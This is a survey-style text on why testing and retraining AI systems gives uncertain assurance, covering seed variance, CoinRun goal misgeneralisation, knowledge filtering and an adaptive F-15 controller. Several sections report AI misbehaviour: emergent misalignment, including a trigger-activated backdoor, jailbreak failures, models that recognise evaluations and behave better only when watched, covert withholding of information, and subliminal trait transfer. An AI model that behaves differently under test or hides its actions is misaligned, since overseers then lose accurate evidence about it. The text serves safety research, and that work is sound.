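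Some differences between copies are only noise from a small test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences by fine-tuning each of two sizes of BERT 1,000 times. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test, but only an estimated 0.21 across the whole source the test examples were drawn from. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation was real. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a language-model project, the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of a benchmark with 1,000 questions. A developer who trains one model with each of two algorithms and compares their scores may therefore mistake chance variation for a difference between the algorithms.

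### The same pattern in vision and medicine

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar differences in several fields. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training). Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

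D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a system that detects eye disease. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data, though there were only 287 of these images. The evidence from ten copies of a skin-disease classifier was weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but this was hard to explain by chance for only one type, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

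For language, they pretrained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on each of two tasks. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 copies did this about equally well, but they differed in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer could have chosen a copy with weaker stereotypes and lost little accuracy.

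D'Amour and colleagues call a training method *underspecified* if it can produce many stores of learned knowledge that score equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. They contrast this with faults that the training data make likely in every copy. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around suspicious moles before photographing them, and one classifier learned to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. Every copy is likely to learn this, because the ink does predict the diagnosis in the training photographs. An underspecified method can produce good copies, but the standard score doesn't identify them. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not the learning algorithm.

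### Retraining language models with safety training

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. They pretrained three models on each of 25 data mixtures, then gave two copies of each model the same safety training with the examples in different orders, producing 150 models of about a billion parameters each. They tested each model on 3,212 *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around refusals, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one. They then compared these rates between pairs of models.

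| What differed between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of the safety-training examples | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run as well | 0.811 |
| Pretraining run and pretraining data | 0.779 |

Repeating the pretraining on the same data changed which prompts made the model fail almost as much as repeating it on different data. The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models, though with a wide margin of error. So testing one model gives some idea of how often a retrained copy will fail, but is a poorer guide to which prompts will make it fail.

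Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The two new models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than models from different seeds did. Even with the same seed, small rounding differences between processors can grow during a long run. In S = A(D, r), the random choices r therefore have to include these hardware differences. An auditor with the code, the data and the seed can't assume that retraining will reproduce the original model's weaknesses.

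The overall failure rate after fine-tuning can also vary by chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tunings for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending only on the random seed.

These are small models, and repeating the pretraining of a trillion-parameter model would be extremely expensive. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern at 150 million, 300 million and a billion parameters, but even the largest of these is a thousand times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. The effect of a new pretraining run was slightly smaller at a billion parameters than at the other two sizes, so it may not be as large in the biggest models.

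### The agent that ran past the coin

Some faults do appear in every copy. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

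A character running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. The trained agent missed it slightly less often. *CoinRun* (2023), which reports a later version of the experiment, suggests that a small advantage like this may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

In another control, the researchers tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When they made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and kept going through it every time. But the learning algorithm also trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict future reward, and the critic assigned its highest value to positions just before the wall. Training with the same reward had produced one network that moved the agent right and another that assigned high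 value to positions near the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

The reward in the code was correct, so an inspector reading it would have found nothing to fix. Retraining with different seeds wouldn't have exposed the fault either, because the resulting agents behaved alike. Testing with the coin in a different place reveals the fault immediately, but only if the tester thinks to move it.

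Changing the training data largely solved the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more often. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had seen coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in new levels. *CoinRun* reports success with a different learning algorithm, but that agent also kept learning in the test levels, without reward information, so the extra experience may have contributed to its success.

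Training data don't always show what a system should do in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference must have come from the network's design and the way it learns, though few people could have predicted it by reading the code.

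These experiments support the earlier argument that a training objective doesn't determine what the finished system will try to do. As Langosco and colleagues point out, the experiments are not evidence of mesa-optimizers, because an agent can head for the wrong place without any internal planning.

### When training on one fault causes others

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a less predictable change in behaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were clearly misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

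The controls suggest that insecure code alone isn't the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code didn't either when the user in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That control used the same learning algorithm and the same assistant answers, and changed only the requests. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a certain trigger. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about it would probably have found nothing wrong.

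Researchers have since produced the effect with other narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found features inside a model that seemed to represent different "personas", and fine-tuning on bad advice made the feature for a toxic persona more active. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches a broadly misaligned solution more easily than one that gives bad advice in a single field, and that the broad solution is more stable.

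Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a narrower solution by changing the learning algorithm. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the update size. None produced noticeably better general behaviour at the same training error or lower. In most cases, the better a model fitted the bad examples, the more misaligned its other answers became. The schedule experiment used only one model and one dataset, and other changes to the algorithm might have a larger effect.

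Zhang and colleagues also trained on real answers to chemistry questions from a public website, partly to rule out hidden traits passed on by text from another model. The most downvoted answers produced more misalignment, but even the most upvoted answers produced some. This suggests that part of the effect is the loss of earlier safety training, not only the spread of bad behaviour.

The result of fine-tuning also depends on what the model has already learned, so examining only the algorithm and the new examples leaves out much of what determines that result. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how it would answer afterwards.

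### Models that recognise a test

The formula for counting tests assumes that a model behaves the same way on a test as on the same kind of input in real use. A model that can tell tests from real use may break this assumption. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run at OpenAI.

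This can happen without any change to the learning algorithm or any code about tests. Many training tasks have an automatic grader, and a model that predicts what the grader will check often scores higher. Training then strengthens whatever learned knowledge helped it do so. Pretraining text also contains many descriptions of AI tests, so a model can learn what they look like before anyone tests it.

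Apollo Research and OpenAI also found evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning also referred more often to being tested, and covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these references. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour also depended partly on recognising tests, so some of it may disappear too.

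Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of inputs in use, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well on those. It would then misbehave on only 0.01% of tests and have a 93% chance of passing all 690. If it could not recognise tests, its chance would be 0.1%. Testers can reduce the problem by using real conversations as tests, but they still need a way to cover situations that rarely occur in them.

### Why training might prefer the wrong solution

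*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests like these can't be enough for widely used general systems. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, and the difference may matter only in new situations. An example from CoinRun is "go to the coin" and "go right".

They also argue that training could prefer a simple solution over the intended one even when the intended one is slightly more accurate. The argument uses *singular learning theory*, a mathematical account of how a Bayesian learner divides probability between regions of possible weights. A simple solution works with a wide range of weight settings, which gives it a head start. Leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a simple shortcut after n examples is

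c ln n − gn,

where c is how much more complex the intended solution is and g is how much more error the shortcut makes per example. If c is 10 and g is 0.001, the shortcut is favoured until about 117,000 examples. At 10,000 examples, the odds in its favour are about e⁸² to 1. At 200,000, the odds against it are about e⁷⁸ to 1.

With enough data, the learner therefore reaches the intended solution, but nobody knows c or g for something like "follow human values". The formula also applies to Bayesian learning, and gradient descent may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment with small transformers in which gradient descent did move from a simpler solution to a more complex one. The simpler solution worked on new problems, while the more complex one had memorised the training data, so a preference for simplicity isn't always bad for safety.

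Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that people need a theory of how data shape a network's internal structure, even though developers have made a lot of progress by trial and error. They argue that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics once accidents at higher pressures and temperatures began to kill people. The comparison is a reason to want such a theory, but it isn't evidence that one is within reach.

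### What many copies can reveal

People can test the algorithm itself by running it repeatedly and testing the outputs of each trained copy, counting each copy as one test. If 100 copies all have some property, people can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of further copies would lack it. All of McCoy and colleagues' copies failed on passive sentences, so another copy would very probably fail too. But those copies started from the same pretrained BERT, so the calculation applies only to further copies fine-tuned from that model. Chang and colleagues had three pretraining runs for each data mixture. If three copies all have a property, people can be 95% confident only that fewer than 63% of further copies would lack it. To show with the same confidence that training produces a dangerous store of knowledge less than once in a million runs, someone would have to train about 3 million copies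 and find no such store in any of them.

Comparing a few copies can still help locate the cause of a fault. If only some copies have the fault, the same data and algorithm can produce a copy without it, and the developer can look for a test that identifies such copies. If every copy has it, choosing between them won't help, and the developer has to change the data or the algorithm, as the CoinRun researchers did by moving some of the coins.

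Disagreement between copies can also serve as a warning in use, because copies tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs, but on 51% of photographs showing objects in unusual settings and positions. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Butler and Finelli examined whether several separately written programs could correct one another's mistakes by voting, and found no good way to justify assuming that the programs fail independently. McCoy and colleagues' copies clearly didn't fail independently. If each copy had made mistakes independently about 16% of the time, all 100 would essentially never have been wrong about the same example, but they were all wrong about 526 of the 9,815 examples in the standard test. Some of those examples probably have the wrong label, but on the rest,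 all 100 copies would have voted for the same wrong answer.

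## Attempts to control what a capable learner knows

Retraining and testing can find faults in a system's knowledge only after the system has acquired it. Some researchers would rather limit what the system learns. A system that learns well but knows nothing about people, money or computer networks has little knowledge it could use to make dangerous plans, and developers can know this without reading its weights. This approach works only if developers can remove knowledge from a system without reducing its ability.

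### Shrinking a system until only the learner is left

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, assumes a difficult starting point. AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands what is inside them, companies are going to use them anyway, and nobody knows how to control them. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes to use these systems' skill at improvement for a different purpose:

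1. Give the AI a copy of itself to rewrite. Instead of a smarter version, ask for the smallest program that can still learn. A candidate has to pass a broad range of tests after studying suitable teaching material.
2. Teach the small learner general study skills, using material that people have chosen and measured. Drexler calls this control over inputs *knowledge metering*.
3. Make several copies and teach each one a speciality, such as proving theorems or designing aircraft.
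4. If necessary, shrink each specialist again, keeping only what its tasks require. This can remove its ability to learn.
5. Start every task from the same saved state, or *checkpoint*, so that the specialist keeps nothing it picked up during earlier tasks.
6. Combine specialists to do work that none of them can do alone.

The "MDL" in the title stands for minimum description length. A vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, so a search for the smallest learner will drop it. The learner can't work out the missing words by reasoning. Drexler asks whether its guesses would produce a dictionary of Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec (an extinct Mayan language). Nor can it work out history, most of biology, or even chemistry, which depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Specific plans for acting in the world depend on such facts, so shrinking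 the learner tends to remove those plans too.

People can remove facts from a learner without first finding them. Drexler writes, "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." If a learner takes up a million bits and then receives ten million bits of lessons, it can't contain an encyclopaedia that needs a hundred million bits, whether it stores its knowledge as weights, rules or anything else. In the notation S = A(D, r), distillation recovers something close to A with an empty knowledge store, and people then control D.

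A size limit rules out broad knowledge much better than it rules out a small dangerous item. A password fits easily into a million bits, and so does a general goal such as "get more computing power", which mentions no particular facts about the world. People can measure the length of the distilled program, but they usually can't prove that a shorter one would have done the job. They also have to rely on an opaque AI to shrink it. To address this, Drexler proposes going back to an early checkpoint, from before the system caused any concern, and distilling it repeatedly as it improves.

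Drexler adds two caveats. First, a system can infer things nobody taught it. People can sometimes set clear limits on what it could infer, but Drexler thinks this may be extraordinarily hard to judge for a sample of everyday knowledge. Second, tasks carry information. A request to design a bridge, for example, might include soil and weather data that reveal where the bridge will stand. Restarting from a checkpoint prevents such hints from building up over many tasks, but one task may reveal a lot by itself.

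The other caveat is that safe specialists could, according to Drexler, add up to a system with practically unlimited abilities, so his techniques can't ensure safety by themselves. He sketches an engineering system in which one program discusses the user's needs in words and diagrams, another turns them into a formal specification, others propose designs and test them in simulation, and a curator saves the best designs in a catalogue. The catalogue gives the system a memory that contains only designs. He thinks people could use a range of such systems safely. But there is no sharp line between circuit design and strategic planning, since both are ways of finding means to an end.

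According to *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, Drexler has also argued that a system can know a great deal about the world and still keep safely to one task, as translation systems do. If he is right, limiting what a system knows is only one of several ways to keep it narrow.

### Raising agents in a world without computers

Jacob Cannell wants to make it safe to test artificial agents by keeping them ignorant of the real world. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he proposes raising them in simulated worlds, or *simboxes*, to find out which designs produce agents that care about others. The simplest simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model. More advanced ones would be fantasy worlds with magic in place of technology, so that agents could show how inventive they are without learning about real machines.

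The agents would be born in the simulation and usually die there. They would have no concept of a computer or a simulation and wouldn't know that human judges were watching. In one scenario, the agent that wins power over its world has to choose between giving up its own life to bring all the others back and ruling forever while they stay dead. The simulators could also copy the losers out of the simulation and ask which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

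Cannell expects containment to be easy because what an agent can do depends on what it has had a chance to learn. He thinks John von Neumann might at best have become another Pythagoras if he had grown up in a village in 400 BCE. He worries more about religion, because agents who expect a god to judge them after death have a selfish reason to behave well, which would spoil the test. The designers would therefore have to create worlds without such beliefs.

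Testing an agent that has never heard of AI has an advantage over current tests. Some language models recognise tests and behave better in them, which such an agent can't do.

However, developers would take the best design from the simbox and train it again on knowledge of the real world before using it. They would therefore be testing A with one D and releasing it with another. Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), objects that the ignorance that keeps agents from escaping also makes the simulation unlike reality, so the same training could produce agents with good aims in the simbox and bad ones outside it. He is particularly worried about what happens when agents go from never having heard of computation to understanding it, because the effects are hard to predict and risky to test in a simbox.

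Cannell replied that people born in 2000 AD know far more than people born in 0 AD, and that this seems to have made little difference to how much they care about one another. He added that designers could give the agents analogues of technological ideas. But his comparison covers only one design, the human brain, and an artificial design may be much more sensitive to its training data. For example, moving a few of the coins in training changed what the CoinRun agents went for.

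Byrnes still thinks simbox testing is an excellent idea, and he wants people to start building the tools now. He would use it mainly to check a theory of why a design should be safe, because testers could use the theory to work out which failures to look for. Without such a theory, good behaviour in a fantasy world is weak evidence about how the system would behave in the real world.

### Removing a subject from the training data

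Drexler and Cannell both assume that a system can be both ignorant and able. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for one subject, biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, after removing documents related to such weapons. They then tested the models with questions about "proxy" knowledge, which is related science that is fairly harmless in itself.

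The filters used a list of key terms that another language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small trained classifier cleared some of the flagged documents, so the filter removed about 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

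A model that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-option test, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test that scores each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than an unfiltered model, but not as badly as models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. The filtered models showed no clear loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

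The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with suppressed knowledge. Ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored suppressed knowledge but had no such effect on the filtered models. This is good evidence that suppression only hid the knowledge, while filtering kept most of it out.

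The protection is still limited. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker with the right text could easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting the text may be harder, since the dataset they used and its tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the filtered models each question with and without its abstract. The models did well when they had the abstract. A method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material made them worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

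Anyone who relies on limiting what a system knows has to control what it receives in use as well as in training. A chatbot with web search can look up much of what its developers filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the chatbot. A company that keeps its model's weights private could let only trusted users connect the model to a library on the restricted subject.

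The researchers tried to strengthen the effect by adding false information about the subject to the training data. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford reported that filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents removed as much medical knowledge while losing less of the knowledge they wanted to keep. Filtering also worked better in larger models. For their largest model, they estimated that reaching the same performance on medical text would take about 7,000 times as much computing power with filtering as without it.

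### Giving a subject its own weights

A data filter depends on correct labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) includes an estimate that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Loosening the filter would keep more useful text but also let more hazardous text through.

Shilov and colleagues let the model read everything, but confine the unwanted subject to weights they can delete. If the subject is biology, they reserve a small part of each layer for it and treat the training text in three ways:

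| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly biology | Change | Stay fixed |
| Clearly something else | Switched off | Change |
| Uncertain | Change | Change |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The model can work without them because it was trained on other subjects with those weights switched off.

The method also deals with much of the biology that nobody has labelled. Once the reserved weights have become good at biology, an unlabelled biology text tends to change them more than it changes the other weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000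 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, where about 3.7% of the text is biology. They reserved 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer and one of its 32 attention heads. After they deleted these reserved parts, the model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained on filtered data that did equally well on other subjects. The method slowed general learning by about 5% or 6%.

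Shilov and colleagues also measured how much biology text each model needed further training on before it matched a model whose biology knowledge had never been removed.

| How they removed biology | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Suppressed it after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtered out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtered out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
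| Deleted the reserved weights | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so a model without its reserved weights needed further training on about two-thirds of that amount. The developer also gets two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

These models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. They didn't test whether deletion removes a dangerous skill, and they expect that a model could still use the deleted knowledge if someone put it in the prompt.

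### Sorting weights by how many texts rely on them

Drexler would apply his method to a system whose knowledge and ability are already mixed. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, tried to separate the two in a trained model. They used OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data.

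*Loss curvature* measures how sharply a model's error rises as its weights change in a particular direction. Suppose a model has learned from 1,000 texts. One direction in its weights supports grammar and has a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average is 1. Another direction supports only one memorised poem. It has a curvature of 100 for the poem and 0 for every other text, so its average is only 0.1. Directions with low average curvature are therefore good candidates for memorised material, and researchers can find them without labelling any text.

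To estimate the averages, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. They wrote each of the weight matrices they edited as a sum of simple components,

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ,

where vⱼ is a pattern in the layer's inputs, uᵢ is a pattern in the error signals that training sends back to it, and Cᵢⱼ is the size of the component. If λᵢ and μⱼ measure how strongly uᵢ and vⱼ appear in the sample, the curvature of a component is roughly λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the components with the highest values and deleted the rest.

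The researchers tested for memorised text by giving the model 64 tokens of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continued with the exact next 48. The edited model recited much less, even from passages that the researchers hadn't targeted. It could still reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given, and it improved on some reasoning tasks. But it became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic.

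The arithmetic result is a problem for Drexler, who lists mathematics among the subjects a minimal learner would have to keep, and historical and biological facts among those it could drop. In OLMo-2, arithmetic got worse along with factual recall. Merullo and colleagues suggest that both rely on narrow, specialised directions in the weights, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sum. A designer could give a compact learner a short procedure for addition, but training hadn't organised OLMo-2 that way.

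This method also can't remove knowledge of a single subject, because it sorts directions by how widely the model uses them. Using it to remove knowledge of weapons would also remove knowledge of birthdays and capital cities.

### Keeping facts in a database

In 2025 Linxi Zhao and colleagues trained language models to look facts up instead of remembering them. Before training, a program marks facts in the text and copies them to a database. If an article gives Napoleon's date of birth, for example, the program inserts a request for "Napoleon, date of birth" before the answer. The model is trained to write the request but not to predict the answer, so training does little to store the date in its weights.

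The models had only a few hundred million parameters but did well on factual tests compared with much larger models. Anyone can read or correct an entry in the database, and deleting an entry removes the fact without retraining.

Marking up the training text takes extra work, and the method suits only facts that fit into a record, such as "Napoleon was born in 1769." The model still has to learn other knowledge, such as a feel for how politicians make excuses, from the text and keep it in its weights. The weights also keep any fact that the program failed to mark.

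### Working out what the data leave out

Drexler's worry about inferred knowledge turned out to be justified. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code number. Afterwards, the models could often say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. The distance to one known city places the unknown one on a circle, a second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third normally settles it. Removing every sentence that named the city would therefore have left its identity in the data.

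The models did this unreliably, especially when they were smaller or the hidden pattern was complicated. In a more worrying case from late 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identified him, but the model began to answer as Hitler.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* didn't reconstruct the missing subject from the remaining biology well enough to beat chance on the stricter test. This may be because they were small, or because the remaining text contained too few clues. A learner can work out where a city is from its distances to other cities, but it can't work out the words of an unknown language from logic. To remove a fact that has left clues elsewhere, developers also have to remove the clues, many of which are useful in themselves. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment,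 the strictest filter removed medicine and chemistry because they contained biology, and the model did worse on those subjects as a result.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Knowledge metering also assumes that people can tell what teaching material contains. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found a case where people can't. The researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from about 12% before fine-tuning. They called this effect *subliminal learning*.

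Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student in this way. When the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, students trained on its numbers sometimes gave misaligned answers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A toy example suggests why. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its number output is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0, and training it to match that output raises both equally, to 0.5. Its liking for owls is then 0.5, although it has seen only numbers. In a different model, where both weights also start at 0, the number output might be c + d and the liking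 for owls c − d. Training it on the same numbers raises c and d equally, so its liking for owls stays at 0.

Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher and imitates the teacher's outputs on any inputs, a small enough training step can't move it away from what the teacher learned. A student can pick up abilities this way as well as preferences. In one experiment, a small network learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits by imitating another network's unrelated outputs on random images.

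Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect is fragile and that rewording the prompts usually prevents it, but a developer can't rely on this. An auditor can't tell from reading a list of numbers or a maths lesson whether the model that wrote it shares its starting weights with the student. The auditor therefore needs to know where the material came from, which matters as much as where the weights came from.

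### Facts are easier to remove than habits

O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with two studies in which developers had filtered out toxic or harmful text. Models from those studies were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. Their developers suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training data works less well on *propensities*, such as a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests, than on precise knowledge. A model doesn't need precise information to be rude, and can learn to be rude from many kinds of text. Details of virology are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a filter can keep most of them out. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the owl experiment, in which a preference survived a filter that removed every word.

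Developers can therefore remove a specialised factual subject with fairly little loss. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their computing power and gave up 8% or 9% of their documents, while Shilov and colleagues' method slowed learning by about 5% or 6%. Developers can also move simple facts into a database. But they have no comparable way to remove a bad habit, or a fact that can be inferred from the rest of the data. Merullo and colleagues could not cut out memorised text without damaging the model's arithmetic.

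None of these experiments produced the nearly empty learner that Drexler described. The models in *Deep Ignorance* with almost no knowledge of biological weapons were still trained on more than 90% of the documents in the original collection, and most of their ability came from that training. Gradient descent is a small learning algorithm that starts with no knowledge, but it needed hundreds of billions of tokens to produce a model of modest ability. Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, but that skill is itself learned from the training text. Nobody has yet found a way to keep it while removing most of the model's knowledge of the world.

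## Aircraft, medical devices and chatbots that learn or are retrained in use

A developer who removes a subject from the training data can test the result before release, but some systems keep changing after that test. A few learn while people are using them, and many more receive new weights every few weeks or months, so their assessors have to judge learned knowledge that doesn't exist yet.

### A fighter that learned in flight

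NASA's F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System project aimed to help pilots control damaged aircraft. Its engineers used one heavily modified F-15 and completed two stages, both more cautious, before letting a learning network move the controls.

The first stage used a neural network that was trained on the ground and then frozen. The network estimated how strongly the aircraft would respond to its controls, and the flight controller used those estimates. Tech Briefs reports that the flights in this stage covered subsonic and supersonic speeds and ended in April 1999.

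The second stage added a network that learned. According to SpaceNews, one program measured how the aircraft was responding, and the new network tracked the difference between those measurements and the frozen network's estimates. In the flights Williams describes in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, this network learned in the air but the controller did not use its output, so engineers could watch its learned knowledge change without risking the aircraft.

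In 2003, Sampath Yerramalla and colleagues analysed the learning network using Lyapunov's method. This involves finding a quantity that can't fall below zero and that learning always reduces, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. They found one and proved that the network settles down if its data keep coming from the same fixed source. An aircraft that changes speed or loses part of its tail doesn't provide such data, so they proposed a monitor to check for instability during flight.

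In 2006 learning networks finally affected the controls. The design was simpler, with separate networks for pitch, roll and yaw. Each multiplied a few measured signals by its weights and added the total to the controller's command. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the learning rule, which ran 80 times a second. It shifted each weight to reduce the gap between the aircraft's actual and intended motion, while a damping term pulled the weight back towards zero.

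The engineers put several restrictions around this rule:

- Every weight had a fixed upper and lower limit.
- The learner ignored small errors. The threshold, or *dead zone*, was 20% above the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated flying.
- A *floating limiter* checked the network's commands. Inside a small window the commands could change as fast as they liked, and the window itself could drift slowly. If a command kept pushing against the edge of the window, or crossed an outer boundary, the limiter switched the experimental system off.
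- Pilots flew only manoeuvres in which the predicted forces on the airframe stayed within 70% of its design limit, and they could return to the ordinary controls at any time.

The weight limits are an invariant, since anyone can prove from the code that no weight will ever leave its range. The limiter works without any information about the weights. It resembles the small program that Jeannin and colleagues proposed for checking ACAS X's advice. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the project needed the limiter partly because the network was experimental software on a single computer with no backup.

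### What two pilots found

To simulate damage, the engineers froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. With it frozen, pulling the stick back also made the aircraft roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings below 4 count as the top level. Both pilots gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 for holding position precisely.

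| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in both |

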